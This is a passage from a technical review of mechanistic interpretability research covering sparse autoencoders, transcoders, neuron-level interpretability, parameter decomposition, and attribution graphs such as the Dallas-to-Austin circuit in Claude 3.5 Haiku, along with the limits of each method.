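An autoencoder never rebuilds x perfectly, and small errors matter more than they seem to. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that passing a model's residual stream through one of the best autoencoders of the time, at a single point, usually made the model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Papers tended to report the loss, a measure of prediction error, on a linear scale, which obscured this. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction takes so much more training. With an autoencoder of 16 million features trained on one of its layers, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model given 10% of the original training. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at many points at once, and their errors can add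 up.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error but create a different problem. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one responded mostly to the letters in such text, one to the digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. The training objective favours it because one narrow feature that fits an input closely incurs a smaller penalty than several broad ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that, in the extreme case, a transcoder could give every training example its own feature, memorising the data without finding any general pattern. When they enlarged their transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew almost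 in proportion, and geometric tests indicated that the additions were mostly splits.

Splitting can also leave gaps in the broad features. A dictionary may contain a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" already covers that case. Researchers call this absorption. It may be a worse problem than splitting for anyone trying to build a higher level on such features, because they couldn't predict the exception from the broad feature's description.

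Two training runs also produce largely different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same data and the same MLP block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. About 30% of the features appeared in both runs. If the features were the network's own units, and the method could find them reliably, the two runs should have shared far more of them.

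Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether all these dictionaries are partial views of a single complete list in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They transferred features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked and improved its reconstructions. Others were only more specific versions of features it already had. Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in an existing autoencoder's dictionary and found that many of them could be broken into parts. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So small dictionaries leave things out and large ones contain compounds, and there may be no size in between that avoids both problems. Leask and colleagues suggested that researchers either look for other ways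 to find canonical units or choose whichever size suits the task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features were useful, which they could be without being canonical. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar kinds. The best single autoencoder feature did much worse. A classifier using about twenty features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The model's activations therefore contained a direction for harmful intent, but the autoencoder had not captured it in a usable form. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because training one requires knowing what to look for, while an autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to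 look for. The team published these negative results in March 2025 and gave autoencoder research a lower priority. By December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it was describing a broader move away from ambitious reverse engineering.

### Back to neurons

While learned features ran into these problems, some researchers went back to the evidence against neurons as the meaningful units, part of which Cammarata had helped produce. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in which a car feature seemed to spread out into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature in superposition for later neurons to recover. But Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published example with the right structure.

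Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. The original network's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With the improvements, and without more neurons or different data, he found 99 to 100% of that layer easy to interpret. He repeated this across a 300-fold range of network sizes. In smaller networks, one car neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger networks separate neurons for specific cars replaced it. Superposition predicts instead that the smaller networks would pack unrelated things together. The pattern he found resembles feature splitting, except that how finely the units divide depends on the size of the network rather than the size of a dictionary that a researcher chose.

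The older architectures may have been harder to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that neurons explained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, less fully and less clearly than the main directions of variation in its activations. This fits Cammarata's view that architecture matters, but it also means researchers can't assume neurons are good units in every network.

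Researchers comparing neurons with autoencoder features in language models had often treated the individual coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons. That output is a vector in the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special role. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by using the activations of the MLP's hidden units.

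Their test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to rank units by their effect on this preference, and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. They then set every other unit to its average activation and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Their measure was

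faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, and "nothing" means that all the units are set to their averages. If the gap is 4 points for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit is complete, the preference should then disappear.

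Circuits of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The ranking method caused most of the remaining gap. A unit's estimated effect is its change in activation between the two sentences of a pair, multiplied by the rate at which m changes with that activation. The usual method averages this rate over several points between the two sentences, which gives noisy results in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the given sentence, used this version only for ranking, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect scores on both tests, comparable to the autoencoder features.

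A sparse circuit isn't necessarily readable, and grammatical agreement is a narrow task. Arora and colleagues partly addressed both doubts by studying questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the step from city to state, and changed the model's answer by altering them. Anthropic researchers had earlier found much the same steps using transcoder features.

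### How readable are neurons?

In recent models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, compute it as

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the block's input, g and u are weight vectors, and SiLU is a function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The g part works as a gate, and when it is open the sign of u · x decides the sign of the activation. A neuron can therefore do one job when positive and another when negative, much like the opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' small networks. The neuron that adds "John", for example, has its gate open only when its activation is negative.

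Cammarata calls the two signs a neuron's poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron whose poles have unrelated jobs would count as two poles with one main job each, so the share of whole neurons with one main job could be lower. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as a single thing.

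Some neurons look incoherent only because the observer has missed the connection. Cammarata followed one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, which responds to the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions until it turned out to detect when the word "boat" was about to come next. The labelling tool had used only the preceding words. But a person who already believes a neuron is coherent can find a connection between almost any two things, so these explanations need tests that do not rely on the explainer's judgement.

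In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested each description by giving it to another model.

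In the prediction test, the judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. The description "Colorado" would pick out passages about Colorado even if the neuron responded only to some of them. The simulation test was harder because the judge had to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers then replaced the neuron's activations with these predictions. Removing the neuron had reduced the network's performance, and the predictions restored 73% of the most that any simulation could have restored. In a further test, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

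How much a 2.9% rise in loss matters depends on how much training it represents. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the original training. The conversion will be different for a model as large as Qwen, but the weak activations probably contribute more than 2.9% suggests.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than at what makes them fire. This can make a puzzling neuron simple. One neuron adds "John", for example, but an automated description based on the text that activates it didn't mention John at all. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally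 represented concepts related to it. The 1% figure covers only concepts added at the same time, so a neuron can still have several uses. A neuron that adds "John" for both a Gospel and a password cracker adds only one concept each time, but predicting when it will fire still requires knowing about both.

Single neurons have practical limits similar to those of autoencoder features. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

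### Are a model's own coordinates special?

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues rotated the coordinates of language models' representations to test whether the original coordinates are privileged. A rotation preserves the distances between points, so if it worsens the match with another system, the original coordinates must have mattered. The researchers gave 627 sentences to twelve models and compared the models' hidden states, the vectors that pass from one network layer to the next, rather than MLP neurons. They paired each unit in one model with its most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences.

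The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the original coordinates matched better in every pair of models. Random rotation also worsened matches with human brain scans, by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. However, the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find matched better than the original coordinates, so they call the original coordinates "partially canonical". Even a small effect is surprising, because theory predicts no special coordinates here. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of its updates for each number separately.

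### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity result came from a single model, so it doesn't show what happens as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (November 2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai applied the same test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

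Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The number needed rose in all four families of dense models, which use every MLP block for every token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
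|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study also qualified the original result. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a block that the Qwen model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included this block, the share of active neurons kept rose from 8% to about 18%, though a better way of ranking the neurons reduced it to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective.

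These results are consistent with the finding that most neurons are readable one at a time, but a person would have to read too many of them. Even if every description were perfect, no one could follow an explanation that listed 286,000 active neurons for one token. Part of the rise may come from the test, because larger models start with a lower loss, which makes a limit of 2.9% of that loss stricter. Still, better descriptions of single neurons will not shorten the list. To shorten it, researchers would need groups of neurons that they can safely treat as one unit.

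### Splitting the weights

Neurons and autoencoder features both divide up activations, but the computation is in the weights, and clean features do not guarantee clean weights. In the pentagon, a later neuron that reads feature 1 along d₁ also picks up feature 2 with a weight of 0.31, whether or not this helps the network. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They argue that these weights would remain even with a perfect set of features, because all features pass through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them apart. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a strong but meaningless connection.

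Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights directly. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

W = Σ꜀ u꜀v꜀ᵀ + Δ

Each term u꜀v꜀ᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how far the input points along one direction, v꜀, and writes that amount along another, u꜀. Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms in superposition.

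The method aims to make only a few subcomponents necessary for each input. A helper network gives every subcomponent an importance g꜀ between 0 and 1 for each token. The researchers then multiply each subcomponent by a number m꜀ anywhere between g꜀ and 1. A subcomponent with g꜀ = 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with g꜀ = 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The model's output should stay the same for every permitted combination of multipliers.

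That is much stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when all the unimportant parts are removed together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would pass as unnecessary under the weaker condition. Under the stricter one, both are essential because removing either alone changes the score. The stricter condition also discourages feature splitting. If the method divided one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important for each input, switching the others back on would make the output too large. Nobody can try every combination, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible.

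Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four network layers and 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, the method used about 10,000, and on average 205 of them mattered for any one token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to forms of the verb "to be". When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in regular use hardly changed, whereas the number of features in their transcoders had kept growing. The method also divided up attention, which autoencoders and transcoders handle poorly. Most attention subcomponents were spread over several heads, so a head may be the wrong unit even though engineers designed it as one. The researchers also used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

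The reconstruction is still far from complete. The model kept the equivalent of 82% of its original training with every subcomponent switched on, but only 8 to 12% with just the important ones. The guarantee about unimportant subcomponents also fails when a search looks for the most damaging combination of them. After 20 search steps, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means identical predictions, and after 160 steps it differed by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but at present some combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts destroy the model's behaviour. Some subcomponents also did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along v꜀ or against it. Cammarata counts poles because of this same difficulty.

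The computation required is another obstacle. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce it by decomposing only the parts that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of the same four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. In a twelve-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised passages with negligible effects on other text. This method makes larger models more practical to study, but it doesn't produce a complete list of units.

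### One correct set of units, or one that works?

Researchers are still looking for a correct set of basic units. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such units should explain a model's activations accurately and remain stable across texts. It argues that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both criteria, and proposes units called atoms instead for Gemma and Llama models.

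Computing was built up in layers without a single correct set of basic parts. An engineer can build the same adder from NAND gates or from NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0, and IBM's System/360 models carried out the same add instruction on different hardware. In both cases, every version gave the same results at the level above, so the choice of parts made no difference to someone working there.

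By that standard, the disagreement between dictionaries is less damaging than it first appears. Asking whether "Einstein" is one feature or a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" may be like asking whether a word in computer memory is one item or a series of characters. Either answer can be right, depending on the task. The important test is whether researchers who start from different units arrive at the same higher-level description. The city and state example is encouraging because researchers found similar steps using neurons and transcoder features, but it is one short chain of reasoning, and those using neurons already knew which steps to look for.

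The comparison with gates fails on accuracy. NAND and NOR circuits are both exact, whereas every learned dictionary leaves an error, and different dictionaries leave different errors. The error need not stop someone from explaining how a model handles a typical sentence, but it matters for a claim that a model never does something, because the exception could be in the part the dictionary left out. Neurons have an advantage here, whether or not they are readable, because their contributions add up to exactly what the MLP block writes to the residual stream, apart from any fixed offset. A researcher who ignores the weak ones at first can therefore check them later.

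## Do the units combine into circuits that explain behaviour?

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know which units affected which others, as well as what each unit represents. A large model has far too many connections to examine one by one. Early work on language models concentrated on attention heads, partly because even GPT-3 has fewer than ten thousand of them.

### Patching an induction head

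Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model will usually continue with "Sally". Elhage and colleagues worked out how very small models do this with two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next, so the residual stream at "Sally" records that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the later head, called an induction head, gives most of its attention to positions where the recorded token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "Sally" and raises the score for "Sally" as the next token.

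The later head depends on what the earlier one has written, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The procedure does not depend on which tokens the text repeats, so it can also work for an invented name.

Elhage and colleagues could get much of this from the weights, because their models had no MLP blocks and at most two network layers. In larger models researchers often use activation patching, which takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the original text and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, the researcher changes the first "Aunt" to "Uncle", and the score of "Sally" falls. The third run uses the altered text again, but the researcher replaces one head's output at one position with the saved value from the first run. The effect of the patch is

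restored share = (m(patched) − m(altered)) / (m(original) − m(altered))

where m is the score of "Sally". If the score is 12 on the original text, 4 on the altered text and 10 after the patch, the patch has restored three quarters of the difference. Patching the earlier head at "Sally" should restore most of it, and patching the same head elsewhere should do almost nothing. To test the connection between the two heads, a researcher can send the patched value to the induction head alone and leave every other component with the altered one.

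Patching needs a well-chosen alteration, so the researcher must already have some idea of what to look for. Heads are also coarse units. In *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues point out that large components play many unrelated roles in different texts. Their method works with learned features and doesn't require an initial guess about the mechanism.

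### Building an attribution graph

The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP block. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one network layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one:

ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖₗ aₖ

Here aₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and the matrix Dₖₗ holds the directions they write at layer l. Letting a feature write to several layers shortens the explanation when a model repeats the same information from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features at layer 1. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph does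 not. If the model really uses this reinforcement, the shorter graph omits part of the mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than average because it included only prompts that the original answered correctly with at most 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement whose predictions differ this often is a poor basis for explaining the original.

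Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate corrected version for every prompt. At each network layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP block's output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention shares and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the model, but because the error terms guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

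Fixing these values makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so a single number describes it:

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source feature and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to the target, added up over all the direct routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. If a target receives 3 from one feature, 1.5 from another and −0.5 from an error term, its total input is 4. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output, and an edge for each of these effects.

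Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output along paths of every length. It takes the sizes of the edges, scales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix P. The total influence is then

P + P² + P³ + …

where P counts direct effects, P² counts paths with two steps, and so on. The algorithm discards the nodes and edges with little influence. The results for one prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym, show how much completeness this costs. Completeness here means roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining features account for.

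| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group related features by hand. In another acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the first letter of "digital" mattered for the answer, "DAG", so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate this step with clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

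Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that simplified stand-ins of this kind can contain concepts that come from the person explaining the model and not from the model. Grouping features by hand could easily introduce such concepts, so it matters that the researchers finish by changing the grouped features inside the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

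### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer by working out the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

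In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital city. The two branches meet at features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, so the model seems to use the two-step path and a shortcut at the same time.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing the graph. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capital of a different state. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

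Suppression alone leaves some doubt, because damaging any important part of a model can change its answer. Swapping features is a more convincing test because researchers can predict the specific wrong answer it should produce. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified its California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". There would be no reason to expect this if the Texas group didn't correspond to anything in the model. The researchers made similar swaps with other places, and the only ones that needed a stronger intervention were to places that aren't US states.

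The sentence "the model finds the state and then its capital" therefore accurately describes part of what happens but leaves out the shortcut. An experiment links this description to the level below.

### How much of the computation is in the graph?

Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they believe even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

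Error terms account for part of the rest. The largest transcoder for Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best one on the 18-layer model. An error term affects other nodes but has no inputs, so a circuit can't be traced back past it. In one case, a user asked in scrambled capitals for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and nobody could trace what had caused the refusal. This is discouraging for safety work, since unusual inputs are often the ones that need explaining.

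A more basic gap is that the method does not explain attention. It holds the attention shares fixed, so it can trace what a head copied but not why the head attended where it did. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph for Haiku has an edge from the first "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" and nothing about "Aunt". The older analysis of a two-layer model explained more. Ameisen and colleagues met the same problem on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens after "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They found three features by hand that respond to correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these mattered.

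Researchers have begun to fill this gap. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, now offers attribution graphs that include attention. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces every part of GPT-2's attention as well as its MLP blocks. One transcoder learns features for the attending token, and another learns features for the tokens it might attend to. About 10 to 20 features are active for each token, and together they rebuild each head's pattern of attention. Such features could in principle identify the match on "Aunt" that the 2025 graphs leave out. This is difficult because attention depends on pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

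The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model's behaviour may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer. These are active by default, but recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to ask why those features were inactive, and a graph of active features has no node for them. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about a made-up Michael Batkin.

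The evidence for the connections that do appear is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with what the graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, good but well short of exact. They also made the same changes to the original model and to its corrected replacement. The effects one network layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with every further layer. Transcoders have no equivalent of the way digital gates correct small voltage errors at each step.

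The tests on individual graphs are also less strict than they look. The researchers usually change several features together and report the layer at which the change has the largest effect. They also hold the MLP outputs fixed up to that layer, so for features before it, some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answer, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

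Reading a graph takes time. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic's summary of the research gives a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains the choice of one token, but current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. The computation behind a single token is probably growing too, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

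### Replications, and what AI agents have changed

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) released tools that let anyone make attribution graphs for several open models. By August, five organisations (Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind) had pooled their results in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, whose opening essay is by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Three separate implementations had reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some others. Both the models and the behaviours studied were small. By August, users had also made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

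Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested transcoders on a behaviour that earlier researchers had partly explained. GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The transcoders recovered interesting structure with little guidance, but Goodfire also saw hints that they divide up the mechanism differently.

One experiment in the joint publication gives a reason not to judge transcoders by their outputs. Researchers trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, and the gap between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The circuit should have become more complete as well, but it became slightly less so. The replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens instead of to error terms, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

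In 2025 the collaborators listed automation as an open problem, asking whether AI agents could propose mechanisms, group the nodes of a graph, design probes and run the interventions. By late 2026 agents were doing some of this for single neurons. Tigges and colleagues use agents to experiment on neurons and describe them. The researchers also examine the small circuits that each neuron takes part in and sort these circuits into modes. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare mode for tornadoes. Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with agents running experiments on a large scale.

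This makes describing the parts much less work, and using neurons also avoids having to train a transcoder, but neither shows which parts belong together. Tigges and colleagues describe a great many neurons and present two case studies of circuits.

Making experiments easier to run also creates a statistical problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An agent that tries thousands of hypotheses has thousands of chances to find such an explanation. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding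 against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. Tigges and colleagues take a step towards this by using random directions as a baseline.

### Does the same circuit turn up again?

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. In a later part of *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen call such graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but don't directly show how it computes x + y. In computing, a NAND gate does the same thing wherever an engineer puts it, and a programmer can write a subroutine once and call it from anywhere. To show that circuits form a similar layer, researchers need evidence that the same mechanism operates on many inputs.

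There is some evidence that circuits are reused. The Dallas and Oakland graphs have the same shape, and the swap shows that the later steps also work with a different US state. Lindsey and colleagues found that features active in arithmetic problems are also active when a very different kind of text requires addition. Some of Haiku's mechanisms work across languages, and these are more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. That is a hopeful sign that larger models will not only be messier.

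In a simpler case, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. The model may have no single mechanism for saying "during", or the transcoder may have split one mechanism into several features, and this test can't distinguish these possibilities. Grouping features by hand hides the problem within one graph but makes graphs harder to compare, since different members of the same group may be active on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the reuse they can detect as a lower bound on the true amount.

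Researchers can also read the connections between features from the weights, without using prompts. The direct connection between two features, called a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. It measures how closely what one feature writes to the residual stream lines up with what the other reads from it. Turner and colleagues describe this as the ambitious hope of reading a network like a program. Unfortunately, many virtual weights are interference weights. In Haiku, many join features that are never active together in millions of tokens.

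Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out the interference by multiplying each virtual weight Vᵢⱼ, from feature i to feature j, by a measure of how often the two are active together:

corrected weight = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is an average over a large body of text. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest raw connections had no clear relation to games. After the correction, more of them made sense. But the result is no longer a description of the weights alone, and it can't be trusted on text unlike the text behind the averages. It also handles suppression badly. If one feature reliably keeps another switched off, the two are never active together and the corrected weight is zero. Those are the connections a researcher would most need in order to show that a model never does something.

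Turner and colleagues have since studied the problem by training a single-layer transformer in which they can examine every connection. They measure how much each virtual weight affects the output and whether it helps or harms the model's predictions. A single layer has none of the longer chains that make circuits hard to follow in larger models.

Wiring patterns also recur. Lindsey and colleagues often saw a source reach its target both directly and through an intermediate step, as Dallas reaches Austin. Biologists call this pattern a coherent feedforward loop. Neuronpedia lists a community project that searches attribution graphs for such motifs. Identifying a motif is much less informative than identifying a gate, because a NAND gate's output is known for every input, while two feedforward loops with different weights can compute different things.

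Induction heads are still the best example of a circuit that recurs across models. Researchers have found them in language models far larger than the ones Elhage and colleagues studied, and their function can be described without mentioning particular tokens. The 2025 replications add more examples, but most of them looked for mechanisms that had already been reported, so they can't show how much of one model's circuitry would appear in another.

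### Where does a circuit end?

The code of a subroutine marks where it begins and ends, but a circuit's boundaries depend on the researcher's criteria, including how heavily to prune. In the acronym example, the circuit had either 236 or 27 nodes depending on the criteria, and nothing in the network determines which count is correct.

If a circuit includes only the parts necessary for an answer, it might exclude a path that contributes half of the support for that answer, because many answers have more than one source. Shone and Dunlap found that Llama recalls facts through several readable paths, so removing one often leaves the answer intact. Ameisen and colleagues reject necessity as a criterion because such redundancy makes it too restrictive.

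A circuit could instead include everything needed to produce the answer. It would then contain many parts that Lindsey and colleagues call "boring", such as features that indicate a prompt is about numbers. Addition fails without these parts, but they don't explain how the model adds. Researchers usually leave them out of their diagrams, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient.

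Individual features can also belong only partly to a circuit. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. Only the "Texas" part of its meaning matters for finding the capital, but the law and government part might matter more on a legal question. It would be misleading either to assign the whole feature to a state-capital circuit or to leave it out.

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) starts from "circuit Darwinism", the idea that training selects circuits somewhat as evolution selects organisms. The author had expected to settle the definition of a circuit later, as a detail. But the theory's predictions changed greatly with the definition, and the obvious definitions didn't seem consistent. The essay concludes that deciding what counts as a circuit is the real problem.

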